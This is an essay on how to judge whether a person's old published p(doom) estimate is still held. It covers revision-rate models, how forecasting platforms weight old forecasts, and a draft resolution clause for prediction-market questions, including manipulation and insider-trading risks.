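For a threshold question, an old number can give the right answer even if the person has abandoned it. In the market on whether a researcher who said 20% two years ago is still above 15%, there is a 62% chance that she still holds 20% if half of all revisions become public. If a revised number is equally likely to be above or below 15%, the other 38% adds 19 points, so the chance that she is above 15% is 81%.

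### What silence shows

Before the resolver searches, the odds that the number is still held are *S*/(1 − *S*). Finding no revision multiplies those odds by 1/(1 − *a*). The odds double if half of revisions become public, rise tenfold if nine in ten do, and stay the same if none do.

Silence is therefore informative only about people who often write or are asked about the subject and who announce their changes. A blogger who posts about AI risk every week and tells readers whenever her estimate changes might have an *a* of 0.9, which gives a two-year-old number an 89% chance of still being held. An executive who avoids the subject might have a 50% chance of being asked about it in two years, and a 20% chance of giving a new number if asked. His *a* is then 0.1, and his silence raises the chance only from 45% to 48%.

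A person who publishes often may still have a low *a*. Yudkowsky publishes his opinions constantly but dislikes giving probabilities, so he could change his number without his readers noticing. *a* also depends on how thoroughly the resolver searches. Someone who checks only Wikipedia will miss many statements, which lowers *a* even for a person who announces every change.

The blogger's 89% also depends on the assumption that she would announce a change but wouldn't bother to write that nothing had changed. If she was equally likely to mention her number either way, finding no mention isn't evidence that she still holds it, and the chance goes back to 45%. She may have stopped writing about the subject. The best evidence that she still holds it comes from posts in which she discusses AI risk at length and would have mentioned a change, but doesn't mention one.

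People may also be more likely to announce a change in one direction than in the other. Suppose an executive's estimate is equally likely to rise or fall, but he would announce 80% of falls and only 20% of rises, because a rise would embarrass the company. On average he announces half of his revisions, so after two years of silence there is a 62% chance that he still holds his old estimate. There is a 30% chance that it has risen without an announcement, and an 8% chance that it has fallen without one. A resolver could then be fairly confident that his estimate hasn't fallen, but much less confident that it hasn't risen.

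### What shortens or lengthens an estimate's useful life

A person is less likely to still hold an old number after major news, especially news that bears on their published reasons. For example, Bengio's 20% depended on how soon human-level AI would arrive, so rapid AI progress could change it. News is less likely to change an estimate that rests on a general distrust of predictions about the end of the world.

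A new job brings new colleagues and sometimes access to confidential information, both of which can change a person's mind. It may also make them less willing to discuss the subject in public. A resolver should then expect the person to revise their estimate more often and be less likely to announce a change, so an estimate from before the move quickly becomes less reliable as evidence of their current belief.

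An old estimate is also less likely to still be held if its deadline was close, because the estimate has to change as the deadline approaches. If the risk is the same every year, two years without the event lower a 10% estimate for a deadline six years away by about a third, but hardly change one for 2100.

A number given in a casual remark may not have been firm even on the day. Victoria Krakovna gave her 20% "off the top of my head", and she might have said 15% or 30% a day later. The model can allow for this by multiplying *S* by the chance that the person would have repeated the number the next day. If that chance is 70%, a two-year-old remark has a 31% chance of matching what she would say now, assuming she has announced no change.

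An estimate from a reasoned essay should last longer, since the author worked it out and would probably reach it again from the same arguments. Even so, Carlsmith changed the estimate in his long report after only 13 months. The essay's more dependable advantage is that its author can record a change beside the old figure, as Carlsmith did.

An extreme view that someone has held for years is also likely to last. A rational person at 95% has at most a 10% chance of ever falling to 50%, so an old estimate of 95% is fairly safe evidence that the person is still above 50%, but much weaker evidence that they are still above 94%. In the Good Judgment Project, forecasters were very consistent in how often they revised, so someone who has kept a number for years is probably slow to revise in general.

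A reaffirmation suggests that the person revises slowly, and it also lets us count the number's age from a later date. Suppose that half of all researchers revise at a rate of 0.1 a year and half at 0.7. A researcher picked at random has a 70% chance of keeping her number for a year. If she reaffirms it after two years, she is probably one of the slow revisers, and her chance of keeping it for another year rises to 81%. A reaffirmation in the person's own words deserves more weight than Hinton's "More or less, yes" to a figure that the interviewer had suggested.

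### How forecasting platforms discount old forecasts

Forecasting platforms regularly deal with stale numbers because they combine forecasts made at different times, and many forecasters never update theirs. Satopää, Jensen and colleagues (2014), in *Probability aggregation in time-series*, studied 2,365 participants in the Good Judgment Project and found that the median forecaster gave one forecast per question. A simple average would give a forecast from the first day as much weight as one made today.

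Metaculus, a site where thousands of people forecast public events, publishes a Community Prediction based on the median forecast, with more weight on recent ones. It keeps only the latest forecast from each person and numbers these from the oldest, 1, to the newest, *N*. Forecast number *n* then gets a weight proportional to

e^√*n*

With 100 forecasters, the newest 12 forecasts carry about half the total weight, and the oldest 50 together carry less than 4%. A forecast's weight depends on its place in the order, not its age in days. If nobody else adds a forecast to a question, an existing one could keep its full weight for years.

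There is good evidence that recency weights improve accuracy. *Principled extremizing of aggregated forecasts* (Sevilla, 2021) compared several ways of combining forecasts on 899 resolved Metaculus questions. The measure was the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it didn't), so lower scores are better. Recency weights improved the median's score from 0.134 to 0.121 and the mean's from 0.138 to 0.122.

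Metaculus also withdraws a forecast automatically if its author doesn't update or reaffirm it. By default this happens after 10% of the question's lifetime, following a reminder email, though users can change the percentage. At 10%, a forecast lasts about ten weeks on a two-year question and seven and a half years on a 75-year one. Metaculus' *Now You Can Reaffirm Your Predictions* introduced a button that enters the same number again with a new date, so that people can separate the forecasts they stand by from those they have forgotten.

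The Good Judgment Project discarded old forecasts instead of giving them less weight. It used earlier seasons to choose what share to keep (Atanasov, Witkowski and colleagues, 2024, *Crowd Prediction Systems*). For ordinary teams, the best choice was the newest 20% of forecasts. For teams of superforecasters, it was 53% or 73%, depending on how the project averaged them. Old forecasts apparently stayed useful longer when better forecasters had made them, possibly because those forecasters updated more often and so left fewer stale numbers.

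*Distilling the Wisdom of Crowds*, a study of more than 2,400 participants and 261 events, found that team forecasts beat prediction markets once the researchers discounted old forecasts, favored people with good records and corrected the average for over- or underconfidence. A simple average did worse than the markets. The abstract reports the combined effect of all three adjustments, so it is hard to tell how much discounting old forecasts contributed by itself. The choice of forecasters can matter more than any of these adjustments, since Atanasov and colleagues found that a simple average of superforecasters' numbers had 15% lower error than the fully adjusted average of ordinary teams.

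Another common method is the exponentially weighted average, which Satopää and colleagues used as a baseline. Each day, the new combined forecast is

new average = α × today's forecasts + (1 − α) × yesterday's average

where α is a number between 0 and 1. A forecast from *k* days ago therefore has a weight proportional to (1 − α)^*k*, which shrinks by the same percentage every day, just as *S* does. This baseline scored worst of the seven methods they compared, at 0.111 against 0.096 for the best. But it was also the only exponentially weighted method that didn't correct for over- or underconfidence, and two versions that did scored 0.102 and 0.104. Much of its shortfall may therefore have had nothing to do with how it treated old forecasts.

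*Kairosis* (Hassoun, Powell and MacKay, 2024) reports that on 650 Metaculus questions, a median with exponential weights had a Brier score of 0.151, worse than the 0.143 of an unweighted median. According to the paper, exponential weights seem natural because, if events that make earlier forecasts obsolete occur independently and at a constant rate, the chance that a forecast is still valid falls exponentially with time. The formula *S* = e^(−*rt*) rests on the same assumption.

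This result fits with Sevilla's if the exponential weights fell too fast. They gave the newest ten forecasts about 65% of the weight, on questions that averaged 893 forecasts. With that many forecasters, Metaculus's formula would give the newest ten about 16%. Discounting removes stale forecasts, but if it leaves only a handful, their errors no longer cancel out.

### Why good weights for an average don't settle one person's belief

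When applied to a single person, most of these methods treat the latest forecast as current, however old it is. They reduce an old forecast's influence only when there are newer ones. Under Metaculus's formula, for example, a lone forecast gets all of the weight, whether the person made it yesterday or in 2011.

The Good Judgment Project kept a person's last forecast at full value when scoring her, but could drop the same forecast as too old when estimating the probability of an event. Both choices were sensible, because scoring held her to her number, while the estimate was meant to be as accurate as possible.

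Platforms favor new forecasts because they tend to be more accurate. Himmelstein, Budescu and Han (2023) write in *The Wisdom of Timely Crowds* that relevant information accumulates as the outcome approaches, so forecasts should improve. But a forecast's accuracy doesn't show whether the forecaster still believes it. A forecaster who has ignored all the news since 2022 still believes his old number, although he deserves little weight in an average. Another forecaster may have abandoned a good estimate for a bad reason, so she no longer believes her old number even though it is more accurate than her current one.

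The average of a list of estimates can also stay accurate after most of the entries are out of date. Suppose a list contains two-year-old estimates from 100 researchers who revise their estimates an average of 0.4 times a year. About 45 of them still hold their listed numbers. If the rises and falls among the rest roughly cancel, as they should on average for people who update rationally, the list's mean will still be about right. Using it as the group's current average then carries little risk, but any one researcher is more likely than not to have changed her estimate.

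The weight given to an old number also can't be turned into an estimate of what she believes now. A 45% chance that she still holds 20% doesn't mean that she now believes 9%, or that her belief lies partway between 20% and her colleagues' average. A number in between might minimize the resolver's expected error, but it could easily be one she has never held.

### Bursts and returns

People revise their forecasts at an uneven rate. Hassoun and colleagues observed that forecasts on Metaculus arrive in bursts, typically after relevant news. Their method estimates when the distribution of forecasts last changed, and weights each forecast by the probability that it came after that change. On a question from 2017 about whether Donald Trump would still be president in 2019, the method found a probable change in early August. Later forecasts got weights of 0.8 to 1, while earlier ones got less than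 0.25. Across the 650 questions, this was the most accurate method they tested, with a score of 0.137.

When people revise in bursts, an estimate's age can be misleading. Suppose people revise at a rate of only 0.1 a year in quiet times, but a quarter of them revise at once after each major event. Over two years with two such events, the chance that a number is still held is 0.82 × 0.75 × 0.75, or 46%, almost the same as in the original model. But a two-year-old estimate can be safer to use than a week-old one. If it was made just after an event and two quiet years followed, there is an 82% chance that it is still held, compared with only about 75% for an estimate made a week ago, just before an event.

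A resolver could look for such bursts by checking whether many comparable people revised their estimates at about the same time. The evidence has to show that their numbers changed, because people who make statements at the same time may be repeating what they already thought, as several did after the resignation at Anthropic in September 2026.

The formula also applies a single chance of disclosure, however many times a person has revised their estimate. If each revision had its own 50% chance of becoming public, the two-year figure would be 67% instead of 62%, because people who revised often would be more likely to have a revision on record.

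People can also return to an old view, as some forecasters did when they moved their AGI dates later in 2025 and earlier again in 2026. *S* is the chance that someone has never revised, so it leaves out anyone who changed their mind and then changed it back. If people leave their old number at a rate of 0.4 a year, and those who have left it return at a rate of *u*, the chance that they hold it after *t* years, ignoring any evidence from silence, is

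*u*/(*r* + *u*) + *r*/(*r* + *u*) × e^(−(*r* + *u*)*t*)

With *u* = 0.2, this comes to 53% after two years instead of 45%, and it never falls below 33%.

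## How should beliefs be recorded and resolution rules written?

Much of the trouble with an old p(doom) starts when somebody writes down the number but leaves out what it was about or when the person said it. A fuller record takes a few minutes to make. Here is one for Hubinger's estimate:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Exact words | "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans", then "I personally think it is >10% within the next decade" |
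| Event | AI kills all humans |
| Horizon | ten years, to 8 September 2036 |
| Conditions | none; Hubinger called the risk from present models low and was worried about superintelligence |
| Statement date | 8 September 2026 |
| Publication date | 8 September 2026 |
| Source | Hubinger's post on X, in reply to Jacob Coxon |
| Last reaffirmation | none known on 5 December 2026 |
| Last known occasion on which someone asked | none; Hubinger volunteered the number |

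The first field needs both sentences, because the "it" in the second refers to the first. It's also best to copy the words from the original. Axios printed ">10%" and Fortune (2026) printed "greater than 10 percent", a harmless difference that appeared within a day. The remark about present models, which Gaydio also quoted, belongs in the conditions field because a reader might otherwise think the number was about today's systems.

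A post has the same statement date and publication date, but a podcast may come out weeks after it was recorded, and a book months after its author settled on a number. Separate fields for the two dates would have made Wikipedia's editors less likely to date Legg's 2011 answer to 2025.

The last field helps a resolver interpret the lack of a newer estimate. If an interviewer asks Hubinger for a new number in 2028 and Hubinger declines, someone should add the refusal and its date to the record.

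### Following a belief over time

A single record can't show whether a belief has changed. There are several ways to collect a series of them:

| Method | What it captures | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Scheduled revisions | unchanged numbers as well as changed ones, with reasons | people who won't publish regularly |
| Repeated interviews | the person's own explanation | consistent questions, unless the interviewer is careful |
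| Timestamped forecasts | the date and size of every revision | whether the person still believes a forecast they have left alone |
| Matched panels | how often people in a group change their answers | who changed, if the answers are anonymous |

The AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, publishes regular updates to its forecasts of when AI will reach certain milestones. In the update for the second quarter of 2026, the forecasters reported that their expected dates had become slightly earlier. Each gave the output of a shared model and explained any adjustments. One thought the model's 70% chance of a fully automated coder by January 2030 was too confident and reduced it to 60%. When a reader asked whether OpenAI's Astra model had affected the forecasts, one forecaster said it hadn't, because they already expected a series of increasingly powerful models.

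The group also admitted that it had been unclear about what it was forecasting. Some members had assumed that governments wouldn't slow AI down, while the published explanations implied that the forecasts allowed for such delays. All later forecasts would assume that AI advances as fast as is technically feasible. Dates forecast before and after this change may therefore not be comparable, but readers at least know when the definition changed.

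Because the updates follow a schedule, they include forecasts that have hardly changed, which people otherwise rarely announce. However, the second-quarter update was late because the group had been busy with other publications. The forecasts are also of dates rather than p(doom), and few people explain changes to their p(doom) so thoroughly, although Robins (2026) did so item by item in *My P(doom) is 17.42%*.

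An interviewer can ask why a number changed, but has to keep the question the same. In December 2025 the economist Noah Smith gave Shapira a p(doom) of 0.1%, meaning total extinction. A couple of months later he was back on the show with a figure of about 10%, which covered extinction or the collapse of civilization. Someone who compared only the numbers would see a hundredfold increase. But Smith said he might earlier have put collapse at 1%, so the increase was closer to tenfold, as in the title of the episode, Shapira's *This Top Economist's P(Doom) Just Shot Up 10x!*

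Shapira then asked what Smith would have said a year earlier, and Smith answered, "Well, probably about ten percent, I think." He then explained that he meant what he would have said if he had known then what he knew now. Without a recording of the first interview, a resolver might have taken the answer literally and concluded that his belief hadn't changed. A list of numbers would also leave out Smith's statement that he had consulted several AI models, which started at 1.5%, and had "badgered" them up to 10%.

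Timestamped forecasts don't depend on anyone's memory. In 2020, users of the forums LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum posted estimates of existential risk with Elicit, a forecasting tool. Each person spread probability over the dates up to 2120 when a catastrophe might cause extinction or destroy humanity's long-term potential, and put the rest on "never". Elicit saved each forecast as a dated snapshot with its own link, and participants could add another later. The estimates covered every cause of catastrophe, so they aren't p(doom)s. One participant warned that their forecast drew on Toby Ord's, so anyone who counted both as independent evidence would count Ord's twice.

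Metaculus also dates every forecast, but when the Elicit thread began, it showed visitors only the combined forecast, so a resolver couldn't look up one person's number. Fatebook, a site for recording personal predictions, is more useful for this if the person shares their page. On either site, a forecast that someone entered in 2024 and never updated may no longer reflect what they believe, as with an old interview.

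Matched panels are the best way to measure how often people revise their estimates, but participants usually answer anonymously. A resolver can use a panel to judge how fast old estimates generally go out of date, but will still need to find out what X thinks.

### Advice for people who write questions

Metaculus' *Question writing and submission guidelines* recommends a test devised by Tetlock, under which a question is too vague if a genuine clairvoyant couldn't tell whether its criteria had been met. "What will X believe about AI doom on December 31, 2027?" probably fails, because even someone who could watch every event of that day wouldn't see X's belief. The question "What number will X give when the resolver asks?" passes because the clairvoyant could see X's answer.

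Metaculus also tells writers to include fallback criteria in case something goes wrong, such as a data source no longer publishing, and to consider how the rules would work if something completely unexpected happened. For a p(doom) question, the data source is a person, who may stop giving numbers.

Metaculus's checklist for moderators warns against questions that depend on someone saying particular words. One of its examples is asking when the losing candidate in the 2020 US presidential election will concede. A public figure under pressure to make a statement often chooses vague or softened words, and forecasters then argue about whether those words count. The checklist makes an exception for formal or well-defined terms.

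Every question about a named person's p(doom) depends on what that person says, so the warning applies to all of them. A percentage is much better defined than a concession and might qualify for the exception, but the pressure is still there. Sam Altman's description of the risk as "Big enough to take seriously" is the kind of answer the checklist predicts. Asking for a number in writing, with the event and deadline spelled out, makes a vague reply less likely but can't prevent one.

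Three smaller items on the checklist would also improve existing questions about p(doom):

- Writers should give absolute dates, so "after January 1, 2027" is better than "after this question opens".
- The headline shouldn't claim more than the criteria do. If the latest public number counts, however old it is, "What is X's p(doom)?" is a misleading title.
- If a question names a source, Metaculus assumes that forecasters are predicting the true answer, unless the writer stresses that the source itself is what matters. Under this default, a resolver could reject Wikipedia's mistaken 50% for Bengio and use the 20% he actually gave.

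### When the rules didn't foresee something

David Manheim, a researcher who writes about forecasting, compares resolution criteria to accounting. American accounting relies more on detailed rules, while international accounting relies more on broad principles such as honesty and consistency. He argues in *Systematizing Epistemics* that rules are useful when people don't trust whoever makes the decisions, or need to know the result in advance. For example, a speed limit is a rule that a camera can enforce. A ban on "unsafe" driving covers more kinds of bad driving, but someone has to judge each case.

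Forecasters usually want clear rules, while the people who read the forecasts want the answer to reflect what the question was meant to find out. Manheim proposes following the wording when it is clear and using the writer's intent to choose between interpretations when it is ambiguous. He also recommends naming in advance the person who will make the final decision.

One of Manheim's examples is a question that depends on a data source that has since closed. The source still shows an old value and recommends another source for new ones. Manheim thinks the resolver should use the new source, because the forecasters were trying to predict the world and not a web page. He adds that specifying in advance that the last posted value will count can make the question worse. A rule that counts a person's last statement as their current belief has the same problem.

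A commenter objected that wording that seems clear to one forecaster can seem ambiguous to another, so they may disagree about whether intent should matter at all. The commenter also thought that unpredictable resolutions did more harm than sometimes getting a better answer did good, especially in a large group of people who don't think alike. That is a good reason to settle foreseeable cases in the rules, but no writer can foresee everything. For example, a press officer might reply for X, "20%, as X has said before." If the question is meant to find out what X believes now, the resolver should ask for X's own confirmation, since the officer may only have looked up the old number.

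### A draft clause

A question titled "What is X's p(doom) on December 31, 2027?" could have these rules:

1. P(doom) means X's probability that AI will cause the death of every human by December 31, 2050. It does not assume that anyone builds superintelligence.
2. Forecasting closes on November 30, 2027. On December 1, the resolver will send X these definitions and ask for a single number. If X replies with one by December 31 and agrees to its publication, the question resolves to that number.
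3. If X does not, the question resolves to the latest number that X gave for the same event and deadline between January 1 and December 31, 2027, as long as it is public by January 31, 2028. The statement date counts, not the publication date.
4. If X says during 2027 that an earlier number for the same event and deadline still holds, that number counts as a new one.
5. A range counts as its midpoint if its upper end is no more than twice its lower end, and if the same is true of the matching chances of survival. A wider range does not count.
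6. If there is no number that counts, or if X dies before December 31, 2027, the question resolves N/A.
7. Y makes the final decision and may not forecast on the question. Where these rules are unclear, Y will choose the reading that best reflects what X believed on December 31, 2027.

For a threshold question, such as whether X's p(doom) is above 15%, rule 5 can be more generous. An answer is good enough if every number it allows is on the same side of the threshold. These are the results in five awkward cases:

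| What X does in 2027 | Resolution of the draft question | Resolution of "Is it above 15%?" |
|---|---|---|
| Says that a 20% estimate from 2025 still holds | 20% | Yes |
| Replies "1–10%" | N/A | No |
| Replies "10%", but for extinction or collapse | N/A | No |
| Refuses to answer, and has given no number all year | N/A | N/A |
| Gives 20% in March and dies in June | N/A | N/A |

The reaffirmation counts only if the 2025 estimate was for extinction by 2050. If X had just said "20%" to a podcast host, then "still 20%" would be equally vague. Rule 4 doesn't cover a statement by X that their view "hasn't changed much", so Y would have to decide under rule 7 and could reasonably accept it.

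The wide range comes from AI Impacts' *Interview with Jacob Hilton on the strength of the evidence*, in which Hilton, an alignment researcher, put the probability of extinction from AI by 2100 at 1–10%. This range is only nine points wide, so under the rule in Manifold's Bengio market it would count as 5.5%, its midpoint. But the top of the range is ten times the bottom, and someone who gives it could easily believe 2%. Rule 5 therefore uses ratios. Hinton's 10–20% would just pass, and Amodei's 10–25% would fail. The condition about survival similarly excludes high estimates whose ranges are too wide. A range of 60–99% passes the first test, but the chance of survival is forty times greater at 60% than at 99%. The factor of two is arbitrary, and a writer could choose another.

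Noah Smith's second interview is an example of the changed definition. His 10% was for extinction or collapse, which is at least as likely as extinction alone, so it would put an upper limit on his probability of extinction. That limit is enough to show that the probability isn't above 15%, but not to give its exact value. An estimate for a narrower event or a shorter period gives a lower limit instead. Hubinger's "more than 10%" by 2036 implies more than 10% by 2050, which would settle a question with a 5% threshold but not one with a 15% threshold.

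The draft doesn't account for a refusal to give a number. If X gave 20% in February and replies in December, "I no longer stand behind any number," Rule 3 would still resolve the question to 20%, which is plainly wrong. The rule needs another sentence: "A number stops counting if X withdraws it." If X doesn't reply, the February number should stand, since people ignore emails for many reasons.

X's death is hard to handle in a real-money market because resolving N/A returns everyone's stake, so a trader who was about to lose would gain from the death. Kalshi tries to avoid this by paying out at the last price before the death, which gives each trader roughly what their position was already worth. It used this rule in 2026, when US and Israeli strikes killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, while a market on whether he would leave office was open. The Defiant's *Kalshi Faces Backlash Over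 Khamenei Market Resolution* reports that Kalshi settled the trades at 39.5% and refunded fees, and that some users were angry because a similar market on Polymarket had resolved Yes. *Kalshi Is Sued Over 'Death Carveout' For Khamenei Trades* (Perera, 2026) describes a lawsuit in which traders allege that Kalshi hadn't properly disclosed the rule. N/A is probably good enough for a play-money market, but the rule should be easy to find whether the market uses real or play money. Metaculus doesn't allow questions about when individuals will die, so a question writer there should avoid making X's death one of the outcomes to predict.

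### Traders, insiders and X

If a bet depends on one person's words, other people have a reason to influence what that person says. In March 2026, bettors had staked more than $14 million on Polymarket on whether Iran would strike Israel on 10 March, not counting intercepted missiles. Military correspondent Emanuel Fabian had reported that a missile hit open ground near Beit Shemesh that day. Fabian (2026) describes what followed in *'86 minutes left. You are the only one responsible for your life'*. Strangers pressed him to write that the missile had been intercepted, and someone circulated a forged email in which he appeared to agree. A bettor offered one of his colleagues a share of the winnings to persuade him. Another, who wrote of losing $900,000, threatened his life. Fabian didn't change his report and went to the police, and Polymarket banned the accounts involved.

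People are unlikely to threaten a scientist over Manifold's play money, but they could easily forge a reply, and the forgery would be hard to detect. A resolver who relies on an email from X should therefore ask X to confirm it from a public account.

The person a market is about can also influence it on purpose. In October 2025, bettors had bet $84,000 on which words speakers would use during an earnings call by the cryptocurrency company Coinbase. Bloomberg Law's *Coinbase CEO Stunt Exposes Prediction Market Vulnerability* (2025) calls such bets "mention markets". At the end of the call, the chief executive, Brian Armstrong, said he had been following the market and read out a list of the words. Traders on Polymarket once bet on how often the rapper Soulja Boy would tweet in a week. Someone tipped him during a livestream and promised more if he deleted some tweets, which he did.

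Staff at the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates real-money prediction markets in the United States, advised in March 2026 that a market may be easier to manipulate if it depends on the actions of one person or a small group (JD Supra, *CFTC Issues Guidance and Advanced Notice of Proposed Rulemaking*). In September, the commission told platforms to address this risk before they list bets on whether someone will say certain words (Law360, *CFTC Warns Prediction Platforms Of 'Mention Market' Risks*). It had already acted against a former congressman who traded on an event he controlled. He agreed to pay $35,000, half of it his profits and half a penalty, and to stay out of trading for three years (Foley & Lardner, 2026).

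Manipulation would be even harder to prove with a p(doom). If X believes 14% but says 16%, a market with a 15% threshold resolves the wrong way, and no one can show that X lied. X might do this for money, to help a friend, or to annoy the traders. Rules can bar X and people close to X from betting, but they can't ensure that X answers sincerely. A threshold far from X's previous numbers gives more protection, since X would have to give a surprising number to cross it.

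Insiders can also profit without influencing anyone. In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety was quietly collecting signatures for a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. On 20 May a Manifold user who knew about it opened a market on whether another prominent statement on AI risk would appear by the end of the month. Traders with no inside knowledge pushed the probability down to 10%. People who had seen the statement, or heard about it, bought Yes, and some of them filled the comments with jokes that made the market look like a prank. The center feared an early leak and asked the market's creator to delete it, but Manifold had no policy of deleting markets for that reason.

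The statement came out on 30 May, and the insiders won mana from everyone who had bet No, including one of the site's best forecasters. He had been almost certain that insiders were trading but had misjudged the timing. The researcher Katja Grace, who had signed the statement, waited until it was public before she bet, but she knew when to keep refreshing the page because she had heard a rumor about the time of release.

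A new p(doom) from X could leak in the same way. A podcast host, a sound engineer and a publicist may know the number weeks before an episode comes out. The draft clause closes forecasting before the resolver writes to X, so nobody can trade on the reply, but it doesn't stop the engineer from trading on an unreleased interview recorded in October. Metaculus's guidelines suggest closing some questions retroactively, so the site could ignore every forecast made after X spoke. That works for scores, but a prediction market would have to reverse trades that people thought were final.

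### The cost of strict rules

Strict rules leave more questions unanswered. With a one-year limit, a resolver who relied on Wikipedia's table in December 2026 would have had to annul 34 of 39 questions. The draft clause is stricter still, because the estimate must also be for extinction by 2050. Even among the five people left, Scott Aaronson's range of 5–50% is too wide for rule 5.

Annulling a question wastes the time of the people who forecast it, and on a prediction market it also ties up their stakes for nothing. Annulments can also bias the overall results. If the public figures who answer a resolver's email are more worried about AI than those who ignore it, the questions that resolve will make public figures as a group look more worried than they are.

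Asking X leads to fewer annulments but takes more work. Metaculus normally rejects any question that would take its staff more than about 15 minutes to resolve. At 15 minutes each, asking all 39 people would take almost ten hours, not counting reminders, follow-up questions or disputes.

Precise rules can also produce a clear but unintended answer. The betting site TradeSports once ran a market on whether North Korea would launch a test missile that left North Korean airspace, with the US Department of Defense as the only accepted source. North Korea launched a missile, but the department wouldn't confirm whether it had left the airspace because it considered that information secret, so TradeSports resolved the market No. The draft clause could fail in the same way if X told a full lecture hall "20% by 2050" in November 2027 and the organizers didn't release the recording until February.

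A writer can avoid some of this by being strict about the event and the deadline and more relaxed about how the answer is obtained, because a mistake in the event or deadline changes what the number means. For a play-money market among people who trust the resolver, rules 1, 3 and 7 may be enough. If thousands of dollars were at stake and the threshold were one point away from X's last number, traders would still have plenty to argue about even with all seven rules.
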